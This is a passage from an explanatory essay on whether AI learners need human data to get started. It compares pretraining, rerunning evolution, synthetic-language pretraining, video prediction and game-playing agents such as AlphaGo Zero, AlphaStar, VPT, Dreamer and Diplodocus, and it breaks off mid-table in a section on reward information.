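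Pretraining also has more in common with animal learning than Sutton allows. He told Patel that animals have basic processes for prediction as well as for trial and error. Gong's model finch learns its tutor's song by prediction, and only later uses what it learned to judge its own singing. A base model also learns to predict what others produce. But hearing a song and singing it are separate skills for a finch, whereas a language model can produce text by sampling from its predictions. It has no correspondence problem because the tokens it receives and produces are the same kind of thing. Pretraining is therefore a form of learning to predict, as in animals, but it also gives the model the correct output, which animals don't receive.

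### Does it matter if a method is unnatural?

Sutton told Sequoia Capital's interviewers that biology is "a source of inspiration but not constraint". By that standard, the fact that squirrels learn without schooling is not an objection to pretraining. Wheels are useful even though animals don't have them, and planes fly well without flapping their wings.

The absence of supervised learning in animals is very weak evidence about whether engineers should use it. It would count against the method if animals could use it and did better without it, but Sutton himself explains the absence by saying that nobody could possibly tell us how to move our muscles. Because correct motor commands weren't available, animals that learned from them never competed with animals that learned by trial and error. Engineers, by contrast, have trillions of tokens of correct outputs for text.

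Finches show that a learner can acquire a complex skill from a remembered example and an internal reward, without anyone supplying the actions. That should encourage people who want to build systems like Sutton's, but it doesn't show that their approach is the only one, or that it would work without the brain a finch inherits.

Javed's point about differently shaped mouths is a more serious objection, because it doesn't depend on biology. The correct output for one speaker may be wrong for another. A doctor who has examined a patient can truthfully write "I found no swelling". A model that learned to produce that sentence from medical notes may write it without having examined anyone. An expert's confidence is appropriate, but copying it teaches a network to sound confident whether or not it can answer correctly. In such cases the network needs feedback that depends on its own knowledge and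 actions, which the original writer can't provide.

Sutton also objected that a language model learns from something that "will never be available during its normal life". This is a fair criticism of learning by imitating actions, since no expert will supply the right answer for each new user. It is a weaker criticism of learning by prediction, because users' replies, new documents and program output keep arriving after release, and a network could keep learning to predict them if developers let its weights change.

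## Can a starting point be made without human text?

Evolution produced human minds before anyone could write, so human text can't be the only possible source of a starting point. Engineers could try to repeat evolution's search on a computer, or to train a network on video or program-generated data.

### Rerunning evolution

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation a rerun of evolution would take, as part of an attempt to forecast when AI would match people. She put the time from the first animals with neurons to the first humans at about 10¹⁶ seconds, or 300 million years. She estimated that all the nervous systems alive at any moment perform about 10²⁵ operations a second in total. Multiplying the two gives about 10⁴¹ operations.

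*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) estimates that there are 10²⁵ neurons in all living animals. It assumes 10¹⁹ insects with a fruit fly's 100,000 neurons each, then multiplies by ten to allow for all other animals. Cotra's figure of 10⁴¹ operations therefore allows each neuron one operation per second. Shulman and Bostrom say that even very simple models of a neuron take about 1,000 operations per second, and that the most detailed take roughly ten billion. Only models that lump many neurons together might need as few as one per neuron, so 10⁴¹ is near the bottom of the plausible range. They conclude that a computer would need to perform 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second to finish the simulation in a year, though the numbers they list put the lower end nearer 10³⁴.

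Leading developers rarely publish how much computation they used to train their largest models, but it can be roughly estimated. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. A model that used a trillion weights on every token and trained on 32 trillion tokens, as many as DeepSeek-V4, would need about 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Cotra's figure is 500 trillion times larger. If the largest runs of 2026 used a hundred times more computation than this, Cotra's figure would still be five trillion times larger.

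But a rerun of evolution wouldn't have to repeat everything. Most natural selection had little to do with intelligence. Much of it went into contests between parasites and immune systems, and into removing the same lethal mutations again and again. Engineers could select only for problem solving and set tests of increasing difficulty. Shulman and Bostrom say this might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they have no good way to tell which. The gap is about 15 orders of magnitude, so the project would be hopeless with a saving of 5 and easy with a saving of 25.

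The estimate also leaves out the animals' surroundings. Evolution took place in the physical world, but a computer would have to simulate one. Shulman and Bostrom think an environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. They may be right, but someone would have to know how to design such an environment.

Their main worry is a selection effect. Everyone who wonders how hard it is for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did, even if that happens on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. So the fact that evolution produced intelligence on Earth doesn't show that another search of the same size would produce it again. A search of 10⁴¹ operations might have only a minuscule chance of success.

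How strongly our existence supports the idea that intelligence evolves easily depends on a dispute in probability theory. On one view, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all observers who exist. All of those observers find that intelligence evolved on their planet, whether it evolves easily or not, so finding this is no evidence either way. A rival view adds that one's existence favours theories on which more observers like oneself exist. This makes it 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times more likely than it seemed before that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom admit that this seems a strong conclusion to reach without examining any animals.

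On the more cautious view, the best evidence comes from abilities that evolved outside our ancestry, because people would exist whether or not those abilities had appeared. Octopuses use tools and have good memories, and their last common ancestor with us was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants are clever too. These examples count against many of the reasons why intelligence might be hard to evolve. But all these animals inherited neurons from a shared ancestor, so neurons could have evolved by luck, and none of the animals shows that the last step to human intelligence was easy.

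Cotra's overall forecast centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* praises much of her report but says this date no longer seems plausible, because AI has advanced too quickly. That advance came from networks trained largely on human text, and it took far fewer than 10⁴¹ operations.

### Searching for a learning rule

Evolution also shaped the rules by which animals learn, and searching for those rules alone takes much less computation. Byrnes expected engineers to keep designing learning algorithms themselves. Since then, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind have shown in *Nature* that a program can discover a very good learning algorithm.

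In ordinary reinforcement learning, people write the formula that turns experience into changes in an agent's weights. Oh and colleagues replaced most of this formula with a second neural network, which takes an agent's actions, rewards and predictions and outputs what the agent should have done and predicted. This network starts with random weights, so its outputs are useless at first. A large population of agents learns from it, each in its own game. The program measures how well the agents do, calculates which changes to the second network would have made them do better, and makes those changes. This process is an outer loop around the agents' own learning, but it uses calculus to find improvements instead of relying on random mutations.

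The researchers didn't specify everything an agent should predict. A standard algorithm might have it estimate its future reward, but here some predictions had no meaning until the teacher gave them one. Several turned out to anticipate large rewards, or how varied the agent's choices would soon be.

A rule discovered on 57 Atari games also worked well on two other collections of games. Adding those collections to the training set, for a total of 103 games, produced a stronger rule, and results kept improving as the games became more numerous and varied. On several difficult benchmarks, the discovered rules matched or outperformed the best algorithms people had designed.

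*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports that the search for the 103-game rule took 60 hours on 2,048 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips. At the chips' top speed, that is about 3 × 10²² operations, or less than a billionth of a billionth of Cotra's figure. But the search's output is correspondingly limited. Each new agent still starts with random weights, and a better rule probably does little to help with the cold start.

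People also designed all 103 games. Gaspard, an independent researcher, tried to avoid human-designed games by using random neural networks as games. The state of each game is a list of 32 numbers, and a random network computes the next state from the current one and the agent's choice among four actions. Half of the reward depends on matching a randomly generated strategy and half on reaching states that another random network scores highly. Many such games would be trivial, so Gaspard kept only those in which a standard algorithm learned to beat simple repeated patterns, and chose 16 of them.

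The resulting rule was better than the untrained one on all 26 test games, including six that people had designed. It was usually worse than DQN, a standard algorithm that DeepMind published in 2015. In LunarLander, where the agent must land a spacecraft, agents averaged −185 points with the untrained rule, 47 with the rule from random games, 94 with DeepMind's 103-game rule and 188 with DQN. The rule was also unreliable. In Space Invaders, three of the five agents did nearly as well as DQN, while two did worse than agents with the untrained rule.

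This was a single run, with about 1/150 of the experience DeepMind used for its 57-game rule. It shows that something about how to learn carries over from meaningless games to meaningful ones. It is still unknown whether enough carries over to compete with a human-designed algorithm.

### Evolution strategies

Other researchers have kept the pretrained network and used evolution's search method to adjust it. In an evolution strategy, a program makes many copies of a network, changes each copy's weights slightly at random, and scores the copies on a task. It then moves the original weights towards the changes that scored well. Suppose one weight is 2.0, and a copy with 2.1 scores 0.6 while a copy with 1.9 scores 0.5. The score seems to rise by 0.5 for each unit added to the weight, so the program raises the weight.

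In practice every weight changes at once, and a single score isn't enough to identify which change helped, so the program has to average over many copies. Generating and storing a separate random change for each of billions of weights also takes a lot of computation and memory. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced a shortcut called EGGROLL. For a table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, its simplest version draws one random number for each row and one for each column, then multiplies them to get the change for each weight. That takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. With large populations, EGGROLL made training more than a hundred times faster.

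*EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) calculates that such crude changes make the search only slightly less accurate. For a table with *m* rows and *n* columns, the variance of the estimate is proportional to *mn* + 1 with fully random changes, and the shortcut adds 2(*m* + *n* + 1). In the example, this raises 16,777,217 by 16,386, or about 0.1%. In tests on models with up to 14 billion weights, an improved version made significant gains for the same running time in 11 of 14 settings, and nine of those gains remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

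Evolution strategies can compete with reinforcement learning as a way to train language models further. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) notes that *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) found them better than the common method of comparing answers within a group, but mostly on one dataset. The 2026 paper also found that they can make a model forget what it knew.

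These experiments mostly started from models that had already learned from human text. The EGGROLL researchers also pretrained a small language model with their method, but on text. So evolution strategies can replace gradient descent, but a network trained with them still needs something to learn from.

### A network that learns languages it has never seen

Random games gave Gaspard's rule something to learn from, and random languages can do the same for a text predictor. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, argue that evolution gives a child the ability to acquire a language and not any particular language. They tried to give a network that ability by training it only on sequences from artificial "languages". These have no words or meanings. For each training sequence, a program creates a new one:

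1. It draws between 8 and 32 nodes, each holding a number between −1 and 1, and gives each node several others to depend on.
2. It gives each node a random formula for calculating its next value from those other nodes. The formula may be a polynomial, a decision tree or a tiny neural network, among other things. The program usually adds a little noise.
3. It lets most nodes change at every step, but some only every 2, 4, 8 or more steps, up to 64. The slow nodes create patterns that extend over long stretches.
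4. After each step, it rounds the first eight nodes to 0 or 1 and reads them as a byte, the unit in which computers store text. A byte has 256 possible values.

The network receives only the bytes. It never trains on the same language twice, so it has to work out the rules of each new one from the sequence so far. Ideally, it would consider every language the program could have drawn, weight each by how well it explains the bytes so far, and average their predictions. Raventós and colleagues found that transformers do something like this with a short list of regression problems, though here the list of languages is endless.

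The researchers trained the network, which has 300 million weights, on 150 billion bytes. They then froze its weights and gave it Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. They measured its loss in bits per byte, which is the loss from the start of this account computed with base-2 logarithms. A network that spreads its probability evenly over the 256 possible values of a byte has a loss of 8. After a million bytes of a language, this network's loss had fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4.

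A million bytes is about 200,000 English words. Frank (2023) estimates that a child hears at most about a million words a month, so the network had received less than a week's worth. It had also never trained on any real language.

It could learn from other kinds of data too. The researchers compared it with gzip, a common compression program, and PPMd, a stronger one that also adapts to the data as it compresses it. A lower number means better prediction.

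| Data | gzip | PPMd | The network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | 2.40 | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| Molecules | 1.47 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Proteins | 4.44 | 4.13 | 3.89 |
| DNA | 2.25 | 2.09 | 1.94 |
| Piano music | 3.93 | 2.99 | 2.63 |
| Speech recordings | 6.35 | 4.90 | 4.18 |

The network learned to count from the sequence 2, 3, 4 and so on. By the time it reached four-digit numbers it could carry, as in going from 1,239 to 1,240, and by five digits it could carry across several nines. After 8,192 examples of which of two three-digit numbers was larger, it was right 97% of the time when one was half the other, but only 68% when their ratio was 14 to 15. People also find close numbers harder to compare. On a sequence that marks which numbers are prime, the network did better than a predictor based only on how primes become rarer as numbers get larger. It made no progress on the binary digits of π,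 which follow a rule that nobody could guess from the digits alone.

### How far short does it fall?

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich say that their network still predicts Wikipedia less well than modern language models do, but they don't measure the difference. Tran and Dang's small GPT-2 allows a rough comparison. Its loss on web text was 3.26 nats, or 4.7 bits, per token, and a token of English is about four bytes, so this is about 1.2 bits per byte. The artificial-language network's figure for English is probably near the top of its range, because the other languages use two or three bytes per character and some of those bytes are easy to guess.

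If the network needs 2.4 bits per byte, it uses 1.2 more than the small GPT-2. That is about 7 extra bits for a six-byte word, which makes the right word about 150 times less likely. A ten-word answer would be more than 10²¹ times less likely, so this network would be a far worse starting point for reinforcement learning on written answers. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the GPT-2 had trained on roughly 40,000 times as much real text.

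Still, the result is the clearest evidence so far that a network can have a general ability to learn without stored human knowledge. Karpathy wants to get his cognitive core by removing facts from a language model, while Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich trained a network that was never given those facts. Merullo and colleagues found that removing memorized material damaged a model's arithmetic. This network, however, learned some arithmetic from examples alone, though its answers about sums were only approximate.

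This ability may not be the part of the core that matters. The researchers tested prediction rather than understanding, and much of the loss in text comes from spelling, grammar and repeated phrases. A network could predict an article about a contract dispute quite well without being able to determine who should win. A core also needs background knowledge to make sense of new information, and no random set of nodes contains it.

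Human text did influence the network indirectly, because the researchers chose the settings of the language-generating program by checking how well the resulting networks predicted real text. But a few dozen settings can hold much less information than a genome. So a small amount of guidance, of the kind evolution could pass on, was enough to make a network good at learning languages in general.

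### Brackets and cellular automata before text

Researchers can also train a network on artificial data before human text rather than in place of it, a method called pre-pretraining. One common source is a language of brackets. Each opening bracket must have a matching closing one, so the network must track which brackets are still open, much as a reader waits for the verb in a long sentence. Another source is a cellular automaton, a grid in which each cell repeatedly changes according to its neighbours. In recent work, a small neural network determines how the cells change.

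Earlier studies reported that training first on cellular automata reduced a model's perplexity by up to 8.6%. Perplexity expresses a model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely tokens, so for the small GPT-2 this would mean choosing among about 24 tokens instead of 26. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) tested both sources of artificial data against well-tuned networks that started from ordinary random weights. Both helped when the network then trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of real text, about as much as a child hears, but the gains shrank as the amount of text grew. When real text was scarce, repeating the same 100 million tokens several times worked better than any of the artificial data.

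*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* suggests that the benefit persists with larger models and longer training than earlier studies used. But it rejects the usual explanation that brackets teach a network something about grammar. If the benefit instead comes from something like practice in looking back at earlier tokens, artificial data may not need to resemble language to be useful.

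An artificial start should help most when there is little text, because a learner with 50 million words depends heavily on what it starts with, while one with 25 trillion can find most of the same patterns in the text itself. Artificial data might therefore do for a network some of what innate structure does for a child. That would be useful for rare languages, but it gives developers with trillions of tokens little reason to change what they do.

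### What about video?

Animals learn from their senses, so video looks like a more natural replacement for text. Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who chairs AMI Labs, has long argued that text contains too little data. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) records his calculation. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye sends signals along a million nerve fibres, and if each fibre carries 10 bytes a second, the child has received about 10¹⁵ bytes. The text used to train a large language model, at 10¹³ tokens and about two bytes per token, is about one-fiftieth of that.

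The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports a more modest version, in which all the text on the internet and the child's visual input each come to about 10¹⁴ bytes. That total for the child would require each optic nerve fibre to carry about one byte a second instead of ten. So the child might have a fiftyfold advantage or none at all.

The number of bytes doesn't show how much can be learned from them, either. At LeCun's original rate, an hour of staring at a wall provides 72 gigabytes. He replies that redundancy is useful because a network that learns by prediction needs patterns to find. But people born blind receive almost none of this data and still learn to talk and reason. Vision can't be the main source of those abilities, although other senses and the child's own actions might be.

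LeCun spent about ten years trying to get networks to understand the world by predicting video. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says he was surprised by how well simple prediction worked for text, and that learning from video is "much harder". He explains that a network can give a probability to every word in a list, but not to every possible next frame, because even a small grey image, 100 pixels square with 256 shades, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions. If a ball might roll left or right, a network that has to output one picture will tend to draw a faint ball in both places.

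The number of possibilities can't fully explain why prediction works less well for video than for text. There are also 10⁴⁷ ways to continue a text by ten tokens, and language models handle this by predicting one token at a time. Researchers have cut video into pieces and predicted those one at a time, but LeCun says this doesn't work very well, because so much of each frame depends on details that nobody could predict from the earlier ones. He wants a network to learn a summary of each scene that leaves those details out, and to predict the next summary instead of the next picture. A summary that never changes would be easy to predict but useless, so the training has to prevent the network from learning one.

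Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich's results show why detail is a problem. Their network beat the other programs on speech by a wider margin than on anything else, but its loss was still 4.18 bits per byte. At 16,000 bytes a second, a usual rate for such recordings, that is about 67,000 bits for each second of speech. A transcript of the same second might have 15 letters, which would take 36 bits at 2.4 bits each. Almost all the loss therefore comes from the sound of the voice and the room, and a network that learns only by reducing this loss gets very little training signal for working out what the speaker means.

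In *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025), the robot learning researcher Sergey Levine offers another explanation for the success of text. He suggests that language models may have copied the results of human thought from what people write, by an "incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". If so, we can't infer from their human-like abilities that the simple algorithm they use probably resembles the one in our brains. People had to work out from experience that objects fall and that promises matter. A language model can pick up these ideas from text without discovering how to get them from experience, while a network that learns from video has to discover how to do that.

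The two explanations fit together. Someone who writes "the glass fell off the table and broke" leaves out the pattern on the tablecloth and the path of every splinter. LeCun wants a network to learn to discard this kind of detail, and writers have already done it. But writers also leave out what everyone knows, such as how hard to grip a glass, so text is a poor guide to those things.

Video prediction has not yet provided as good a start for reinforcement learning as human text has, as the trouble with mazes in *Wan-R1* illustrates. But if Levine is right, we can infer little from the success of language models about how well a better method might learn from the senses. The experiments with simulated chicks suggest that at least some of what animals know about the world can be learned from quite a small amount of video.

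## Does starting from human examples help or hurt in games?

Games allow a more direct test of whether human data helps than language does. Researchers can train one program on records of human play and another without them, then compare the two at the same task. They have done this in several games, with very different results.

### Go

According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, Go is so subtle that nobody found good rules of thumb to program in. Programs had to learn from records of human games or by playing against themselves. DeepMind's AlphaGo did both. One of its networks learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through reinforcement learning. Another learned to predict who would win, and the program used both to guide a search through possible continuations. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015.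 A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, then presented AlphaGo Zero, which never trained on a human game. It starts with random weights and improves in a loop:

1. Before each move, it runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. These favour moves that its network rates highly, moves that have turned out well so far and moves it has rarely tried.
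2. It chooses a move that the simulations explored often, and plays both sides this way until the game ends.
3. It trains the network to predict which moves the simulations explored most, and who won.
4. The improved network guides the next round of simulations.

Every game has a winner, so the program has a signal to learn from at the start. The search also gives the network a target for every move, which means much of the training is imitation learning in which the network copies the program's own search.

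After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. But its network was also better designed. Silver and colleagues found that two design changes each added about 600 Elo points. A 200-point lead on that scale means winning about 75% of games.

For a fairer comparison, DeepMind trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict moves in human games. It chose the same move as a professional 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's network. It also played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours of training. Predicting human moves is a different goal from winning, because a network that predicts them well also copies people's mistakes.

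However, that network only imitated, whereas Karpathy and Patel want to start with imitation and continue with RL. The program closest to their proposal was AlphaGo Master. It used the same network design and training algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept some hand-designed features. In January 2017 it beat top professionals 60–0 online. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, then beat it 89–11.

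| Program | Starting point | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | Human games | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | Human games | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Random weights | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Master was rated 1,119 Elo points above the version that beat Lee Sedol, though both started from human games. AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, was rated another 327 points higher. Most of the improvement therefore came from better methods. We can't tell how much of the last 327 points came from dropping human games, because AlphaGo Zero also dropped the hand-designed features. Starting from human games didn't limit AlphaGo Master to human strength.

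In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. In 100-game matches, it beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the champion shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. At Go, it won 60–40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

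AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but it used 5,000 specialized chips to generate its practice games. A single chip would have needed more than two years to generate as many. During training, AlphaZero discovered and often played the 12 most popular human chess openings. Human opening theory would therefore have been a fairly good starting point, but AlphaZero had enough practice to do without it.

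### StarCraft

In StarCraft II, two players build armies in real time and see only what is near their own units. An agent has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions before it finds out whether it has won. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe DeepMind's agent for the game, AlphaStar, which used human data in three ways:

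- It first learned to imitate recorded human games.
- During RL, it received a penalty when its action probabilities differed from those of the imitating network.
- In some training games, it also received a reward for following a strategy taken from a human game, such as the order in which to construct buildings.

AlphaStar ranked above 84% of ranked human players after imitation alone, and above 99.8% after 44 days of RL. The researchers also measured what each use of human data contributed, in smaller tests on one map with one type of army.

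| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| RL with no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then RL | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and human strategies | 1,540 |

On this scale, a bot that never acts has a rating of 0 and the game's own "very easy" bot has 418, so the agent without human data was worse than an opponent meant for beginners. RL alone added only 84 points to imitation. Including the penalty, which kept the agent from drifting away from its starting point, added another 380.

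The agent without human data still received rewards, since one side usually wins. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (Vinyals et al., 2019) gives the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft before it can use them well, it loses more often, so RL teaches it to stop building them. Human games show the agent a complete strategy with aircraft, including parts it would need thousands of well-chosen actions to discover. The paper says that without some prior knowledge there would be "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies.

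That may be too strong, because the smaller tests stopped after 10 billion steps, and a much longer run or a better algorithm might have done more. OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, another complex video game, by self-play without human games. But its developers gave it partial rewards for things like collecting gold, which is another way for people to supply knowledge.

AlphaStar started from human examples but still didn't play like a person. Diego Schwimer, a professional player, called its play "unimaginably unusual" and wondered how much of the game human professionals had explored.

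General knowledge from text seems to help a game-playing agent less than recorded games do. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) tests EpicStar, a StarCraft II agent that uses a language model with added memory. It won 67.5% of its games at difficulty level 5 but only 30% at level 6.

### Minecraft

To get a diamond in Minecraft, a player must collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, make a stone pickaxe to mine iron, smelt the iron in a furnace, and make an iron pickaxe. This takes an experienced player about 20 minutes. Many people post videos of themselves playing, but the videos don't record which keys they pressed.

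Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI found a way around this in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022). They paid people to play while a program recorded their key presses and mouse movements. A network trained on about 2,000 hours of these recordings learned to work out a player's actions from video. This is easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the network can also use the later frames. The researchers used this network to label 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a second network to imitate the labelled actions.

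They then used RL to teach agents to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. An agent that started with random weights earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. Chopping one log takes 60 consecutive frames of attacking. An agent that attacks on a random half of all frames has a (1/2)⁶⁰ chance, or about 10⁻¹⁸, of doing this in any given 60 frames.

An agent that started from the imitating network learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces, but not to smelt iron. The network had probably tried smelting too rarely for RL to reinforce it, which was a second cold start later in the game. After the network had extra training on videos of the early game, RL produced an agent that found diamonds in almost 20% of episodes and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal did so in 15% and 12%, respectively. As with AlphaStar, a penalty for departing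 from the pretrained policy was essential. Without it, the agent obtained only the first four items, probably because it forgot later skills while practising earlier ones.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023; a version appeared in *Nature* in 2025) describes Dreamer, an agent that learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without any human examples. Dreamer is much like the agent Sutton described to Patel, with a world model and a value function. It improves its policy by practising inside the world model's predictions, about 15 steps at a time, and uses the value function to estimate the rewards after that. Dreamer found at least one diamond in each of its ten training runs, and none of the three other algorithms tested found any.

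| | OpenAI's best agent | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Human examples | 70,000 hours of video | None |
| Controls | Mouse and keyboard | Simplified |
| Experience during RL | 16.8 billion frames | 100 million steps |
| Length of an episode | 10 minutes | Up to 30 minutes |
| Episodes with a diamond, at the end | Almost 20% | 0.4% |
| Main computing cost | 720 GPUs for 9 days, then 80 for 6 days | 1 GPU for 9 days |

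Both agents could earn rewards before finding a diamond. Dreamer received one point for each of 12 items, from a log to a diamond, once per episode. Baker and colleagues gave larger rewards for later items and also rewarded quantity. Their agent earned an eighth of a point for each of its first eight logs, 4 points for an iron pickaxe, and 2⅔ points for every diamond. These more detailed rewards still didn't help the agent that started with random weights, because it could rarely earn even the first ones.

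Simpler controls help explain how Dreamer got diamonds from scratch. It crafted items with simple commands instead of dragging them around a menu, and the researchers changed how blocks break so that it didn't have to hold a key down as long. With these controls, even PPO, a standard RL algorithm with no world model, averaged 5.1 points from scratch. So the controls probably made the first rewards easier to reach, and the world model helped Dreamer get from there to diamonds.

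Its successor, Dreamer 4 (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025), went back to human examples and was the first agent to find diamonds without any practice in the game itself. As *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* explains, Dreamer 4 learns its world model from 2,500 hours of people playing, starts its policy by imitating them, and then improves the policy with RL inside the world model. The overview compares this to the way developers train language models. Dreamer 4 used about a hundredth as much data as the version of OpenAI's agent that had only learned from recordings, and did much better. This approach could be useful for robots, since they practise slowly and can break things.

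### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Players can use their armies to support their own attacks or those of other players, and it is hard to win without help.

Self-play has a theoretical advantage in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. In these games, an agent can aim for an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can beat on average. Vinyals and colleagues note that one form of self-play, in which an agent trains against all its earlier versions, converges to such an equilibrium.

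With seven players, that guarantee no longer holds. There can be many equilibria, just as drivers in a country can all keep left or all keep right. Seven copies of one program may settle on habits that work well among themselves but badly with people, and self-play gives them no information about which habits people have.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), by Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta, covers Diplomacy without negotiation. Their agent, DORA, learned a two-player variant without human examples and became better at it than people. They also trained an agent from scratch for the seven-player game, but its strategy was incompatible with those of agents that had started from human games.

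Meta's next agent, Diplodocus, combined self-play with a penalty for departing from human play. The best policy under this penalty gives each move a probability proportional to *h* × e^(*Q*/λ), where *h* is the move's probability according to a network that imitates people, *Q* is the value the agent expects from the move, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose people choose one move 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, but the rarer move is worth 0.1 more. If λ is 1, the agent chooses the rarer move 11% of the time. This rises to 23% if λ is 0.1 and 94% if λ is 0.02. The agent can therefore improve on human play where the gain is large and follow human habits where the gain is small. If people never make a move, however, *h* is zero and the agent never makes it either. That is sensible with human partners, but it could rule out a brilliant move in Go.

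In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third. Cicero, which Meta announced in 2022, used a similar penalty and a pretrained language model to play the full game, including negotiation in English. Over 40 online games, it scored more than twice the human average.

### When does starting from nothing win?

In Go and chess, a learner had an exact simulator that took little compute to run, a clear reward that was useful from the first game, and no need to cooperate with people. The simulator may be the easiest of these to overlook. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaGo Zero knew the rules perfectly, so it could calculate the exact result of every move it considered. Searching ahead this way is much harder in StarCraft, which has hidden information and an enormous number of possible actions.

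When one of these conditions is missing, starting from nothing can still work if engineers change the task. Simplified controls helped Dreamer earn its first rewards, and partial rewards helped OpenAI Five. Such changes also require people to understand the task, so they only partly replace human examples.

Outside games, the conditions rarely all hold at once. Karpathy told Patel he had always doubted that games would lead to general intelligence. He wanted something more like an accountant, so he chose web pages for his work on Universe. He now thinks the field's early focus on games was a misstep, but also that his own project came "way too early".

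The web lacks most of what made Go easy to learn from scratch. Baker and colleagues gave booking flights as an example of a task that can be very hard to learn with RL. Suppose a booking takes only five correct clicks in a row, each from 50 possibilities. A random sequence would succeed once in about 312 million attempts, which would take around 50 years at one click a second. Real bookings also require typing names and dates. An engineer could add partial rewards, but would have to do so for each kind of task. Practice on live websites is also slow, and each successful attempt would buy a real ticket.

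Karpathy thinks agents of that time lacked the "power of representation" that language models now provide. Dreamer suggests an agent can learn useful representations from its own experience, at least in a world where random actions reveal a lot. Random clicks reveal much less of the web. An agent clicking at random could eventually learn what "non-refundable" means by buying and cancelling many tickets, but a network trained on text starts with a good idea of it.

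Mathematics and programming are closer to Go because a computer can easily check results, but a learner still needs a way to get started. The people who maintain software also have to understand it, so human conventions have some of the importance they have in Diplomacy.

In text-based adventure games, knowledge from text can help an agent without controlling every decision. *PriorZero* (Xiong, Pu and colleagues, 2026) adds a small language model to an agent that learns a world model and searches ahead with it, as AlphaZero does with the real rules. Before each search, the agent averages the language model's probabilities for the next move with its own. If the agent gives each of 50 moves a probability of 2%, and the language model gives "open the door" 60%, the search starts with a probability of 31% for that move. The search doesn't use the language model's probabilities for later moves,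 and RL gradually adjusts the language model to the game.

In two of the four games, the agent with a language model reached high scores much sooner than the one without. In Zork, a long dungeon adventure, it finished with a higher score. In the fourth game, a detective story, the agent without a language model did well early on, but the agent with one eventually passed it. The language model alone, with no further training, did poorly in the detective game. Its knowledge was more useful for choosing what to try than for judging what worked. Some of that knowledge may have been specific to Zork, since walkthroughs of the game have been online for decades.

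## How far can reinforcement learning take a pretrained language model?

In the text adventures, the language model's knowledge was most useful for choosing what to try. Similarly, when a pretrained language model learns from rewards, its pretraining determines which answers it is likely to produce at first, and the rewards then make some of them more likely. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities this way.

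### How much information is in a reward?

Suppose a program marks each answer right or wrong, and the model is right with probability *p*. On average, one mark carries this many bits of information:

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

A pass-or-fail mark carries at most one bit of information on average, which happens when the probability of a correct answer, *p*, is 0.5. When *p* is one in a million, the mark carries only about 0.00002 bits, because it is almost always "wrong" and therefore predictable.

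| Chance of a right answer | Bits per attempt | Attempts per bit | Chance that eight answers include both right and wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
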